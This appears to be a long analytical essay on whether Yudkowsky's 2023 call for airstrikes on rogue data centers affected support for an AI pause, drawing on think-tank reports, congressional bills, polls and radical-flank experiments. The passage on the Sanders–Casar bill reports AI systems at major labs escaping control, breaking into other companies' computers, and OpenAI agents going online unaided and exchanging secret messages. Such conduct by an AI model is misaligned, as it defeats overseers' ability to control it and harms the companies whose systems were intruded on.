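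The comparison cannot isolate the effect of mentioning strikes, because the two texts differed in almost every other way. Schmidt, a former head of Google, has influence in Washington that Yudkowsky does not. The paper was written for security specialists, while TIME has a general readership, and it asked its readers to worry about rival powers, which they already did. The comparison does show that mentioning strikes on data centers does not by itself prevent an author from getting a hearing from security analysts.

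### What Jacob Stokes wrote and what he said

Jacob Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a prominent Washington think tank. His report *Superpowers and AGI* came out on August 27, 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs as well as people on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes takes no position on whether AGI is coming, but he assumes for the report that it is near or already here and asks how it would affect the rivalry between the United States and China.

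The report's sober summary describes China's interest in AGI as "messy and still-developing" and says that AGI may never matter as much to Chinese researchers as it does to Silicon Valley. Its nine recommendations include diplomatic channels with China. The one that caused the trouble is for the government to run a scenario exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" to stop China from developing AGI. Neither the summary nor the introduction mentions strikes, so someone who reads only those pages could easily conclude that journalists had made them up.

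The report considers what a country that had fallen behind might do. It first suggests sabotage, by infiltrators or by cyberattack, then discusses military strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, including strikes before China has finished building it. Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps*, a French account that quotes him. He wanted officials to examine the option but did not recommend that they use it.

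At an online event on September 3, a week after the report appeared, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He added that thinking through the details would help policymakers, as it had when an earlier generation learned how nuclear weapons worked and reasoned from the science to policy. The South China Morning Post reported his remarks, and Chinese-language sites repeated them.

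*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), a Futurism article, quotes Stokes as writing that bombing "would cross a major threshold" in relations with China, then presents his spoken remark about thinking through "the particulars of that" as though it were the next sentence. At the event, "that" referred to the intelligence the agencies would need, but in the article it seems to refer to the bombing. The article opens by describing his idea as "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens", and places his unqualified statement that conventional munitions can destroy a data center under the headline.

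Other outlets shortened the proposal even more. *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), on the German technology site WinFuture, called it a "crazy proposal" in the headline. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, left out the scenario exercise. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese-language news site, conceded that a think tank does not decide American policy, but argued that discussing such strikes in public poisons the atmosphere. It also quoted the American arms analyst William Hartung, who thought it extremely reckless to attack data centers over what they might do in the future.

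The technology press portrayed Stokes's report as a madman's plan to bomb China, even though he had the credentials and cautious wording that critics say Yudkowsky lacked. Apparently, talk of bombing a data center draws that kind of headline no matter who raises it. This is some comfort to Yudkowsky's supporters, but less to anyone who hopes careful drafting can prevent such headlines.

### Data centers as targets in real wars

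Iran had already attacked data centers by the time Stokes published his report. In March 2026 its drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centers in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then issued a list of dozens more targets, including sites run by Microsoft and Google.

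In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company, after Russia had struck data centers in Ukraine. Connor Martin writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that ordinary Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around. A few days later, Ukraine hit an unfinished data center owned by Russia's largest bank.

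Iran and Ukraine hit data centers because their enemies depended on them, much as armies have long hit railways and power stations. Neither was trying to prevent superintelligence. The raids on Yandex probably set back Russian AI, since the company's supercomputers were in the buildings and Russia will struggle to replace the American chips. But one Russian university estimated that the country was already three to five years behind the leaders, and Martin expects the strikes to make almost no difference to the global race.

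The wars have nevertheless changed how people react to the idea of an airstrike on a data center. In 2023 readers had to imagine one, and many imagined the start of a nuclear war. By late 2026 they could read about several in the news, along with Amazon's admission that it could not recover data stored only at two of the Gulf sites. Balents treats protecting data centers as an ordinary problem of defense policy and never mentions superintelligence or a halt. An analyst who took up the subject after March 2026 could have come to it through news of the strikes, without a magazine article suggesting it.

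### Whether the article influenced the analysts

Hendrycks and his co-authors don't cite the TIME article, as they might have if it had opened up the subject. They cite Yudkowsky only for his idea of a "pivotal act", a single drastic step by which the first owner of a powerful AI stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. The opening pages of Stokes's report don't mention him. Wilkins, a journalist, did recall that Yudkowsky had suggested something similar in 2023.

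The missing citation is weak evidence that the article did not influence the paper. Hendrycks works on the same dangers as Yudkowsky and almost certainly knew of the best-known article about them. An author who wants generals to take a paper seriously also has a good reason to leave out a source that people associate with nuclear war. The article could therefore have influenced the paper even if citing it would have been embarrassing.

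The article could have influenced both works, but the timing doesn't favor that explanation. *Superintelligence Strategy* came out almost two years after the article, and Stokes's report followed seventeen months later. Meanwhile AI had become much more capable, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that startled Washington only two months before Hendrycks and his co-authors published. Both works give reasons of this kind. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that AI researchers now anticipate superintelligence and that a race for it could lead to a war between great powers. Stokes worries that China could overtake the United States with a surprise breakthrough. War in the Gulf may have made Stokes's readers more receptive, but it came too late to affect the earlier paper.

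Yudkowsky and Stokes differ most in what the strikes would be for. Yudkowsky wanted everyone to stop, including the United States, and wanted China to help enforce the halt. Stokes would use strikes to help the United States reach AGI before China, and if China gets there first, he wants the United States to be ready to copy or steal the technology.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is somewhere in between. Its threat applies to the United States as much as to China, and the paper opposes a crash program to build an American superintelligence because other states would sabotage it. But it expects AI development to continue and argues that the United States should be good at it, with more chip factories at home and AI in its weapons. One LessWrong commenter considered it a selling point that governments could adopt the strategy without believing that AI is hard to control, as long as they believed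 that superintelligence is possible and that somebody else might get it. A government persuaded by that argument has no particular reason to support a halt.

So the growing talk of strikes is poor evidence that the airstrike line widened the debate in the way its defenders' argument requires. If davekasten is right about Washington, security analysts discuss force against every serious threat without needing permission, and only needed a reason to count AI as one. Yudkowsky may have helped give them that reason through his twenty years of warnings, as did Hinton, Bengio and many others. But that contribution is separate from his nine words about an airstrike, and the analysts might well have discussed strikes even if he had never written them.

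### The bills before Congress

Legislators are a better test, because some of them have proposed measures similar to Yudkowsky's. His essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* mentions a data center ban whose backers added a chip-export condition after hearing from him. The essay doesn't name the bill, but it is almost certainly the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on March 25, 2026. Sanders had visited Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI in February, and the essay appeared in April.

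The bill would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data center until Congress passes laws that make AI safe, protect workers and keep electricity bills from rising. Companies could still train new models in the data centers they already have. The bill's fourth section would forbid the export of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country that lacks comparable laws, which closely matches Yudkowsky's description. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the export ban is meant to stop a global race that could end with somebody building "an AI that destroys the planet".

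This is a much stronger case for influence than either security paper. The timing fits, and the export ban and Yudkowsky's treaty are both meant to keep dangerous AI from being built elsewhere. Yet the influence he describes came from a remark he made to the bill's backers, three years after the TIME article. Congress was also used to restricting chip exports by then, so somebody else could have proposed the condition.

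The bill doesn't credit Yudkowsky. Its findings quote warnings from Elon Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton and several others, mostly very rich men or heads of companies. They also quote the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, but not the TIME article. The drafters may have thought Yudkowsky would be a liability. They may equally have preferred to quote people in the industry, since a billionaire's warning about his own product is harder to dismiss. The bill relies on subpoenas, inspections, building permits and export controls for enforcement, and doesn't mention military force.

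Sanders went much further on September 3, the day Stokes spoke at his online event. With Representative Greg Casar of Texas, he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists the penalties for breaking the ban as the "corporate death penalty" for companies and up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which it compares with the punishment for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The United States would also try to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world" through international agreements, work with allies and export controls.

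A senator was thus proposing a worldwide ban close to Yudkowsky's halt. The announcement is explicit about punishing offenders within reach of American courts, but for a foreign government that went ahead anyway, it proposes only diplomacy and restricting its supply of chips. It does not mention that enforcement might involve an airstrike. The case for considering strikes came that Thursday from a man who wanted America to stay ahead.

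Sanders and Casar explained their timing by pointing to recent events, which could alarm a legislator without any thought experiment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that some of their AI systems had escaped control and broken into other companies' computers. In July the public learned that more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI had gotten onto the internet on their own and exchanged secret messages, and that the company had taken almost two weeks to notice.

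### How other politicians responded

Sanders sided with "doomers", as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) put it, a position that doesn't fit neatly on either the left or the right. In August, Axios asked possible 2028 Democratic presidential candidates about his call for a pause. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that none of them embraced it and almost none criticized it. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to objecting, asking, "A pause is fine — but then what?" He wanted to know how the country would use the time to plan for its energy needs.

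A pause seems to have reached the edge of the Overton window. Politicians with national ambitions can safely decline to attack it but won't yet endorse it. Many British parliamentarians have signed ControlAI's statement, but signing it doesn't commit them to a pause.

The data center moratorium has found some sympathy more widely. James McGovern, Rashida Tlaib, Terri Sewell and other Democrats sponsored the House version, the U.S. House's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in June. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican senator, said that the bill's sponsors were getting at "the real concern people have". Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* attributes the bill's appeal to worries about jobs, electricity prices, children and safety. The airstrike line has no bearing on electricity prices, and most people with these worries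 have probably never heard of it.

Both that newsletter and Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass. One professional forecaster put its chances at "less than zero". Republicans controlled Congress and the White House, and the various opponents of AI did not trust each other. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labor, told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks about human extinction were "alienating" to some people on the labor left, who regard such warnings as advertising for the industry.

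### The companies and the president

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies publicly committed to slowing down. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) attributes the commitments to the leaders of "Anthropic, OpenAI, and others". They had been moving that way all year. In January Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and in February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms.

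Protesters can claim some credit for the first of these statements. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began a two-and-a-half-week hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices. They demanded that the company promise to stop releasing models if everyone else did. Google never agreed. Four months later, a journalist at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other companies joined, and he answered, "I think so." Trazzi's campaign deliberately leaves out the details of how a pause would work, because they are complicated and supporters of a pause disagree about them.

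The same condition, that everyone else must stop, led Yudkowsky to write about airstrikes. But a company can only make promises about its own conduct, and military enforcement would have been out of place in such a promise. The Associated Press reported in September that Amodei wanted the government to grant a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could talk to each other about safety. Sam Altman replied that safety work need not wait for the exemption.

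President Trump rejected new guardrails on the industry. Attributing this to Yudkowsky would be far-fetched. Vice President Vance's objections to limits on AI were about China and the big technology companies, not airstrikes.

Trump has been more willing to discuss the subject with China. He and Xi Jinping talked about AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and, according to CNAS, told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Sanders, quoted by Responsible Statecraft before a summit between the two, said he was "surprised and delighted" to find AI safety on the agenda.

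## What opinion polls can and cannot show

American voters seem less wary of a pause than the possible presidential candidates who declined to endorse one. Since April 2023, pollsters have repeatedly found more support for a pause than opposition to it. The polls can't show whether Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes affected that support, because none of them asked about airstrikes and a national poll is too imprecise to detect the effect of a sentence that most voters never read. His defenders can take the results as a sign that the line did no harm, and his critics can reply that support would have been higher without it.

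### The six-month pause

On April 3, 2023, five days after the TIME article, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". YouGov told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and gave no argument against one. Of those asked, 69% supported a pause (41% strongly), 13% opposed it, and 18% were unsure.

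After some criticism in the press and on social media, YouGov polled another 1,000 people from April 7 to 11 and showed each of them one of three wordings at random. A question with no arguments got 57% support and 22% opposition. The original wording got 61% and 19%. A version that added the critics' view, that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research, got 60% and 20%. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because only about 330 people saw each wording, and comparing groups that small can reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more.

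Support for a pause under the original wording fell eight points in roughly a week. YouGov had dropped an earlier question about AI overtaking human intelligence, moved the pause question behind several questions about human extinction, and limited the poll to citizens. Any of these changes could have lowered the figure. The letter was also no longer fresh news, and, as a critic of Yudkowsky might point out, people were reading about airstrikes at the time.

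Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, polled 2,444 adults later in April and found less support, with 51% for a pause and 25% against. The group told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed, and it thinks this more neutral wording may explain the lower figure. The answer options probably mattered too, since a fifth of its respondents said they were neutral, an option missing from YouGov's results.

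"About 60%" is a fair summary of support in April 2023, but that support was probably shallow. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. The group also warned that polls on such an unfamiliar subject may collect "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up because a pollster asked.

### From a pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute published a much more ambitious poll in October 2025, the month it called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5 and reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Thirty percent said that nobody should ever develop "superhuman AI", and about 34% would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Sixteen percent wanted companies to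 carry on as usual or go faster.

A campaigner can quote the combined 64%, and an opponent can quote the 30%. The institute's headline, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), covers both groups, while Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* put the 30% directly under its headline. Neither number measures support for Yudkowsky's halt, which need not be permanent and would also cover systems far less capable than superhuman AI.

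The respondents had just read that superhuman AI systems could "outmaneuver human organizations", that many researchers thought they might arrive within months or even weeks of expert-level AI, and that critics warned of "extreme risks". The description also mentioned enormous benefits, so it wasn't one-sided. But the answers show what people think after a short briefing, and most voters have never read anything like it.

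Just under two-thirds of the same people supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Those shares add up to well over 100%, so more than a third of the sample must have supported both. Someone could, for example, want a pause followed by regulation. But the poll doesn't show how many people would still choose a pause if strict regulation were the alternative.

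The latest polling suggests that stopping AI development entirely remains a minority position. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

### Asking about speed

Pollsters more often ask whether AI is moving too fast. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives 2023 results from AIMS, a survey of attitudes to AI, and from the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation. Pew Research Center, in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, asked much the same question three years later. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported another poll for the news site Semafor.

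Other polls offered a choice between caution and a competing goal. Gallup asked people to choose between safety rules and faster development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which the choice was between being careful and staying ahead of countries like China.

| Poll | Date and respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS | 2023, US adults | Pace of AI development | 49% too fast, 30% fine, 2.5% too slow |
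| AI Policy Institute | 2023, Americans | Slow down or speed up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Gallup | 2025, US adults | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible | 80% keep rules, 9% go fast |
| Fox News | December 2025, registered voters | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
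| Pew Research Center | February 2026, US adults | Pace of AI | 63% too quick, 19% about right, 2% too slow |
| Semafor | September 2026, voters | Pace of AI | Half too fast |
| AP-NORC | September 2026, 2,140 US adults | Pace of AI in the US | 64% too quick, about 25% about right, 8% too slow |

The Fox News result is striking because officials who resist a pause usually bring up China. But the word "careful" appeals to people, and a company can call its work careful without pausing anything. When the AI Policy Institute added detail to its question, the share of respondents who wanted to speed up rose from 8% to 15%, while the share who wanted to slow down stayed at 72%.

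The polls in this table are weak evidence of how opinion has changed, because the pollsters asked different questions. People can pick polls that show a change in whichever direction they prefer. The share worried about speed rose by 15 points between the AIMS poll in 2023 and the AP-NORC poll in 2026, but fell by more than 20 between the AI Policy Institute poll in 2023 and the Semafor poll in 2026. Even the last two polls, taken in the same month, differ by about 14 points.

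### Why a change after March 2023 proves little

A before-and-after comparison needs a poll from before the TIME article. YouGov's first question quoted the pause letter, so that series has no earlier figure.

Comparing polls on regulation from before and after the article can be badly misleading. Rethink Priorities cites a Monmouth University poll from January 2023 in which 55% favored a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Its own poll asked a very similar question in April and found 70% in favor. The 15-point gap probably reflects differences between the polls rather than the article's influence. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and offered fewer answers to choose from. The share expecting AI to do more good than harm was also far apart, at 9% in the Monmouth poll and 48% in the Rethink Priorities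 poll. If the two polls were comparable, Americans would have become much more optimistic about AI while warnings about it multiplied.

Even a consistent series of polls would also reflect GPT-4, the pause letter and the other warnings of that spring. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, asks people to name three things that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who mentioned AI rose from about 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, which the group thinks may be due to coverage of ChatGPT. The group's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share has since reached 24%.

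More people also have direct experience of AI, so they can form an opinion of it without reading anyone's article. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who had never used an AI tool fell from 33% to 27% in a year.

The effect of the line would also be tiny in a national sample. Suppose one adult in ten had come across it, which is probably too many, and it lowered support for a pause among those people by ten points. National support would then fall by one point. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it would miss a change of that size in either direction, even though a ten-point shift among the people who had seen the line would be quite serious.

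### Opposition to data centers

In 2026 many Americans turned against data centers, the buildings Yudkowsky had written about. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% opposed new ones in their area, 12 points more than in February and March. But Americans' broader views of AI hardly changed over the same period, so growing alarm about AI is unlikely to explain the rise.

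tokenfeed's *Americans fear AI data centers more than nuclear plants* summarizes a Gallup poll in which 71% opposed an AI data center near their homes, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear plant. The opponents mentioned water, energy, pollution and utility bills. People with those worries would be satisfied if the company built somewhere else, and Yudkowsky would not.

AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* describes a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. It found that 63% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans would bar a local data center that came with no rules on AI, while 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept one that came with "guardrails". Some of the opposition to data centers may therefore be about AI itself. But people who would accept a data center in return for safety rules are not asking for a halt,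 and the survey does not connect their views to an article from three years earlier.

### What happened to people who read the article

*Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, came closest to testing Yudkowsky's TIME article itself. In April 2023, the group showed seven articles and videos, including Yudkowsky's, to Americans on the survey site Prolific, with about 50 people for each. Everyone answered the same questions before and after.

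Averaged across the seven, the share who said labs should pause for at least six months rose from 24% to 39%. The share who wanted the government to impose a pause if the labs didn't act rose from 22% to 35%. The Observatory names only Fox News as an exception, which suggests that support for a pause also rose among Yudkowsky's readers, although they had just read about airstrikes and a nuclear exchange.

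Yudkowsky's article was even better at convincing people of the danger. Existential Risk Observatory found that his readers raised their average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points, the largest increase for any of the seven. An earlier TIME article, co-written by the Observatory's director, Otto Barten, produced an increase of about 4 points. Yudkowsky's readers also became more likely to vote in a referendum on a pause. Their average score rose by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, tied with a CNN video of Stuart Russell for the largest rise. But that question measured turnout, so people eager to vote against a pause would also have raised the score.

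Support for a pause by the labs ended up highest, at 54%, among people who had watched Russell or the New York University professor Gary Marcus argue for the six-month pause. It was lower among people who had read Yudkowsky. His line about airstrikes may not explain the gap, because the margin of error is about 14 points with 50 people in a group, and because Russell and Marcus were arguing for the pause that the survey asked about, whereas Yudkowsky called it too little.

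The study is the best evidence against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that reading about airstrikes turns people against a pause, but it is still weak. The Observatory describes no comparison group that saw nothing, so some of the change may come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to hear. A commenter warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Observatory replied, correctly, that its sample was large enough to detect big changes, but that doesn't make the sample typical.

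The participants had also read the whole article, not just a headline, and nobody read a version without the airstrike line. The line could have lowered support for Yudkowsky by, say, ten points while the rest of the article raised it by the same amount.

The 2025 book has had a similar test with an even less typical audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended an event about it at Harvard in March 2026. After the event, half put the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or near-extinction at 70% or more, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The attendees had chosen to come to an event about human extinction, so they were not representative of voters. The survey did not ask about a treaty or airstrikes.

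### Questions about force

No known poll has asked whether states should use force against a data center that breaks an AI treaty. The closest known study is *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, an experiment on 42 people from a LessWrong channel on the messaging app Telegram. About half of them imagined being president of the United States in a scenario where China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, China would soon hand it control of the military, and every adviser recommended an immediate strike "using all available capabilities".

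In that situation, 38%, or about eight people, authorized the strike. Those who had read the scenario also put the chance of a robust American and Chinese pause within the next century at 19%, compared with 13% among those who had not. The higher forecast fits the hope that talk of war makes cooperation easier to imagine, but it doesn't show support for a pause. A similar scenario did not significantly change attitudes to cooperation among about 40 Americans from outside that community. The original scenario also contained no treaty and no warning to China, so agreeing to the strike was quite different from agreeing to enforce a halt.

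The 2023 polls hint at how the public might view the other notorious sentence in the TIME article, about accepting some risk of a nuclear exchange. In YouGov's second poll, 66% were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity, compared with 46% for AI. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. Yudkowsky, who ranked the two dangers the other way around, was asking readers to accept more risk of nuclear war, the danger they feared most, to reduce one that few of them took as seriously. Neither pollster asked about that trade, but it's hard to imagine many people accepting it.

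### An experiment that could answer the question

A randomized experiment could isolate the effect of mentioning an airstrike. Every participant would read the same few paragraphs about the danger of advanced AI and the same proposal for an international pause, from the same invented organization. What came next would depend on the group:

- The *pause* group reads nothing more.
- The *treaty* group reads that countries would enforce the pause through a treaty, with inspections, tracking of chips, and sanctions.
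- The *strike* group reads the treaty text, plus a sentence saying that if everything else failed, members would destroy the illegal data center with a conventional airstrike.
- The *misquotation* group reads the treaty text, plus a sentence saying that the organization wants to "nuke" data centers in countries that refuse to stop.

Participants would then say whether they supported the pause and how much they trusted the organization. The researchers would tell the misquotation group afterwards that its text was false.

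The most important comparison is between the strike group and the treaty group, because their texts differ only in the airstrike. Comparing the strike group with the pause group would mix the effect of the airstrike with the effect of mentioning enforcement. The gap between the strike and misquotation groups would show how much damage comes from misstating the weapon, the error Yudkowsky complains about.

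Polls need to ask about trust separately because the argument from candor is mainly about trust. People might dislike the airstrike, and support the pause a little less, but think better of an organization that admitted what enforcement could involve. In that case, critics would be right that mentioning airstrikes reduces support for the pause, and Soares would be right that candor makes people trust the organization more.

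The groups would have to be large. Suppose that 55% of the treaty group supports the pause and that the researchers want to detect a fall to 50% in the strike group. By convention, they would accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and would want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

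n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.55 and 0.50, this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group.

Four groups would need about 6,240 people, less than a third of the number YouGov polled on April 3, 2023. Keeping the risk of any false alarm at 5% across all three comparisons would take about 2,080 people per group. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 55% to 53%, would take about 9,700 per group, so a result of "no significant difference" from the smaller survey would not rule out a loss of two or three points.

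This design tests what happens when one organization both asks for a pause and mentions an airstrike, but the Overton window argument concerns two different speakers. Testing it would take two more groups, in an arrangement similar to one researchers have used to study other movements. Both groups would first read an article by a writer who wants a halt, but only one group's version would include the airstrike line. Both would then read an unrelated organization's pause proposal, which doesn't mention force. Among people who saw the airstrike line, support for the pause should be higher if the line widens the window and lower if it discredits moderates. All six groups together would need about 9,400 people.

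Some participants should see only a headline, because many people encountered the line that way in 2023. The researchers should also ask everyone again a few weeks later, because a shocking sentence might lower support on the day and then be forgotten, or it might be the only thing participants remember.

An experiment run now would be more useful for helping advocates decide whether to mention force than for judging how readers reacted to the TIME article in 2023, because the drone attacks of 2026 may have made an airstrike on a data center sound less outlandish. A survey panel would also include very few senators or their aides, whose reactions matter more to a treaty than those of most voters. They would need a separate study, and researchers would have difficulty recruiting 1,560 of them for each group.

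## Experiments on radical demands in other movements

Researchers have run experiments similar to the one proposed above on other movements, mostly animal rights and climate. They disagree about whether radicals help a movement's moderates, but there is more agreement that radicals lose support themselves. Most of the studies concern blocked roads and damaged property, so the few that tested radical demands are the most useful for judging an article that only made a proposal.

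Historical cases alone can't show whether radicals help moderates. Haines found that white donors gave more money to moderate Black organizations in the 1960s as more radical ones became prominent. But a group may also turn radical because a moderate rival is already winning people over, in which case the moderates' success would have caused the radicalism. An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers choose at random who reads about radicals.

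### What a group does and what it wants

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested tactics and agendas separately. In the first experiment, 1,116 people, recruited online in equal numbers from Republicans, Democrats and independents, read about an animal rights group. Depending on the version they read, the group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or for people to stop eating animals altogether. Its tactics were either peaceful marches or a combination of blocking traffic, pouring blood and entrails over meat trucks, and sometimes advocating violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group and rated it.

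When the first group used radical tactics, average support for the second group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.01 when the first group was peaceful. In the second experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, support for the moderate group rose from 69 to 73 out of 100 when the other group had damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and thrown stones at their employees' cars. Both gains are about 0.14 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. Participants saw the moderates' methods as less radical by comparison and identified more with the moderates, but their views on the wider cause did not change.

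A radical agenda had much less effect. Some participants read that the first climate group wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and others read that it wanted to phase them out of cars and heating over 15 years. The difference changed support for the moderate group by about half a point out of 100. Given the sample size, the true effect could be from a loss of about two points to a gain of about three. In the animal rights experiment, the radical agenda made people identify slightly more with the moderates but did not noticeably raise support for them.

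This is a problem for the claim that the airstrike line widened the debate, because the line was a demand. Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics matter more than demands because tactics are things a group has really done, whereas a group can write its mission statement to look good. The proposed airstrike is far from a completed act, since it is something unnamed governments might one day carry out under a treaty nobody has signed.

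The result is less decisive than it looks, though, because participants in the climate experiment rated the radical and moderate tactics 46 points apart in radicalness, but the agendas only 26 points apart. A sufficiently startling demand might produce a contrast too, and bombing a foreign data center is more startling than giving up petrol in a year. The animal rights experiment also counted advocating violence as a tactic, so readers who thought Yudkowsky was calling for violence may have put him in the same category as the activists with the entrails.

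The experiments give much clearer evidence that radical groups themselves lose support. In the animal rights study, demanding an end to all use of animals cut the first group's support from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the loss from radical tactics, and did almost nothing to help the other group.

### Moderates who endorse or disown the radicals

The moderate group in those experiments never mentioned the radical one. Researchers in Austria repeated the climate experiment with 1,407 people and had the moderates either endorse the other group or distance themselves from it. When the moderates endorsed the other group, its use of radical tactics raised support for them by only 0.07 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. When they distanced themselves, the gain was 0.48, more than three times what the Americans had found for moderates who said nothing about the other group.

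If this holds for demands as well as tactics, a moderate group that disowns the airstrike line might end up more popular than if Yudkowsky had never written it. The time spent disowning it would still be a drawback, as critics would point out. Most pause campaigns have not tried disowning the line, at least in their published plans, and PauseAI usually leaves treaty details to MIRI, which is closer to endorsement.

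Simpson and colleagues also warn that a countermovement could erase the moderates' gain, or turn it into a loss, by persuading the public that the moderates and the radicals are one group, as Andreessen tried to do with AI's critics.

Smaller experiments suggest that the benefit is unreliable even without such opponents. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave 485 people in Britain a fake newspaper article about a protest against a university's cuts to sustainable catering, and gave 455 Americans one about a campaign against fracking. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British experiment. In the American one, its only effect was to reduce support for the radicals, and people who already sympathized with the cause reacted more strongly than others.

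### Harm to the whole movement

Two of the three researchers who found that radicals help moderates had earlier helped to show that extreme protest reduces support for a movement. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments that described protests for causes including animal rights, opposition to Trump and opposition to abortion. Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site, reports 3,399 participants in total. People supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalized property. They thought such protests immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and stopped identifying with them. Sympathizers reacted this way as well as neutral observers.

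The two sets of findings are compatible because people in the 2020 experiments judged the movement whose members had behaved badly, while people in the 2022 experiments judged a second group that had not. Whether radicals help or hurt a movement can therefore depend on whether the audience knows that a second group exists.

Feinberg and colleagues call the problem a dilemma because protests that reduce support for a movement can also bring it attention and put pressure on institutions. They have suggested that a little-known movement might consider starting with extreme action and becoming more moderate later. Yudkowsky's defenders could cite that advice, since few people in March 2023 had heard that AI might kill everyone. But the pause letter, which Musk had signed, was already getting plenty of attention, so the campaign needed a shock less than most new movements do.

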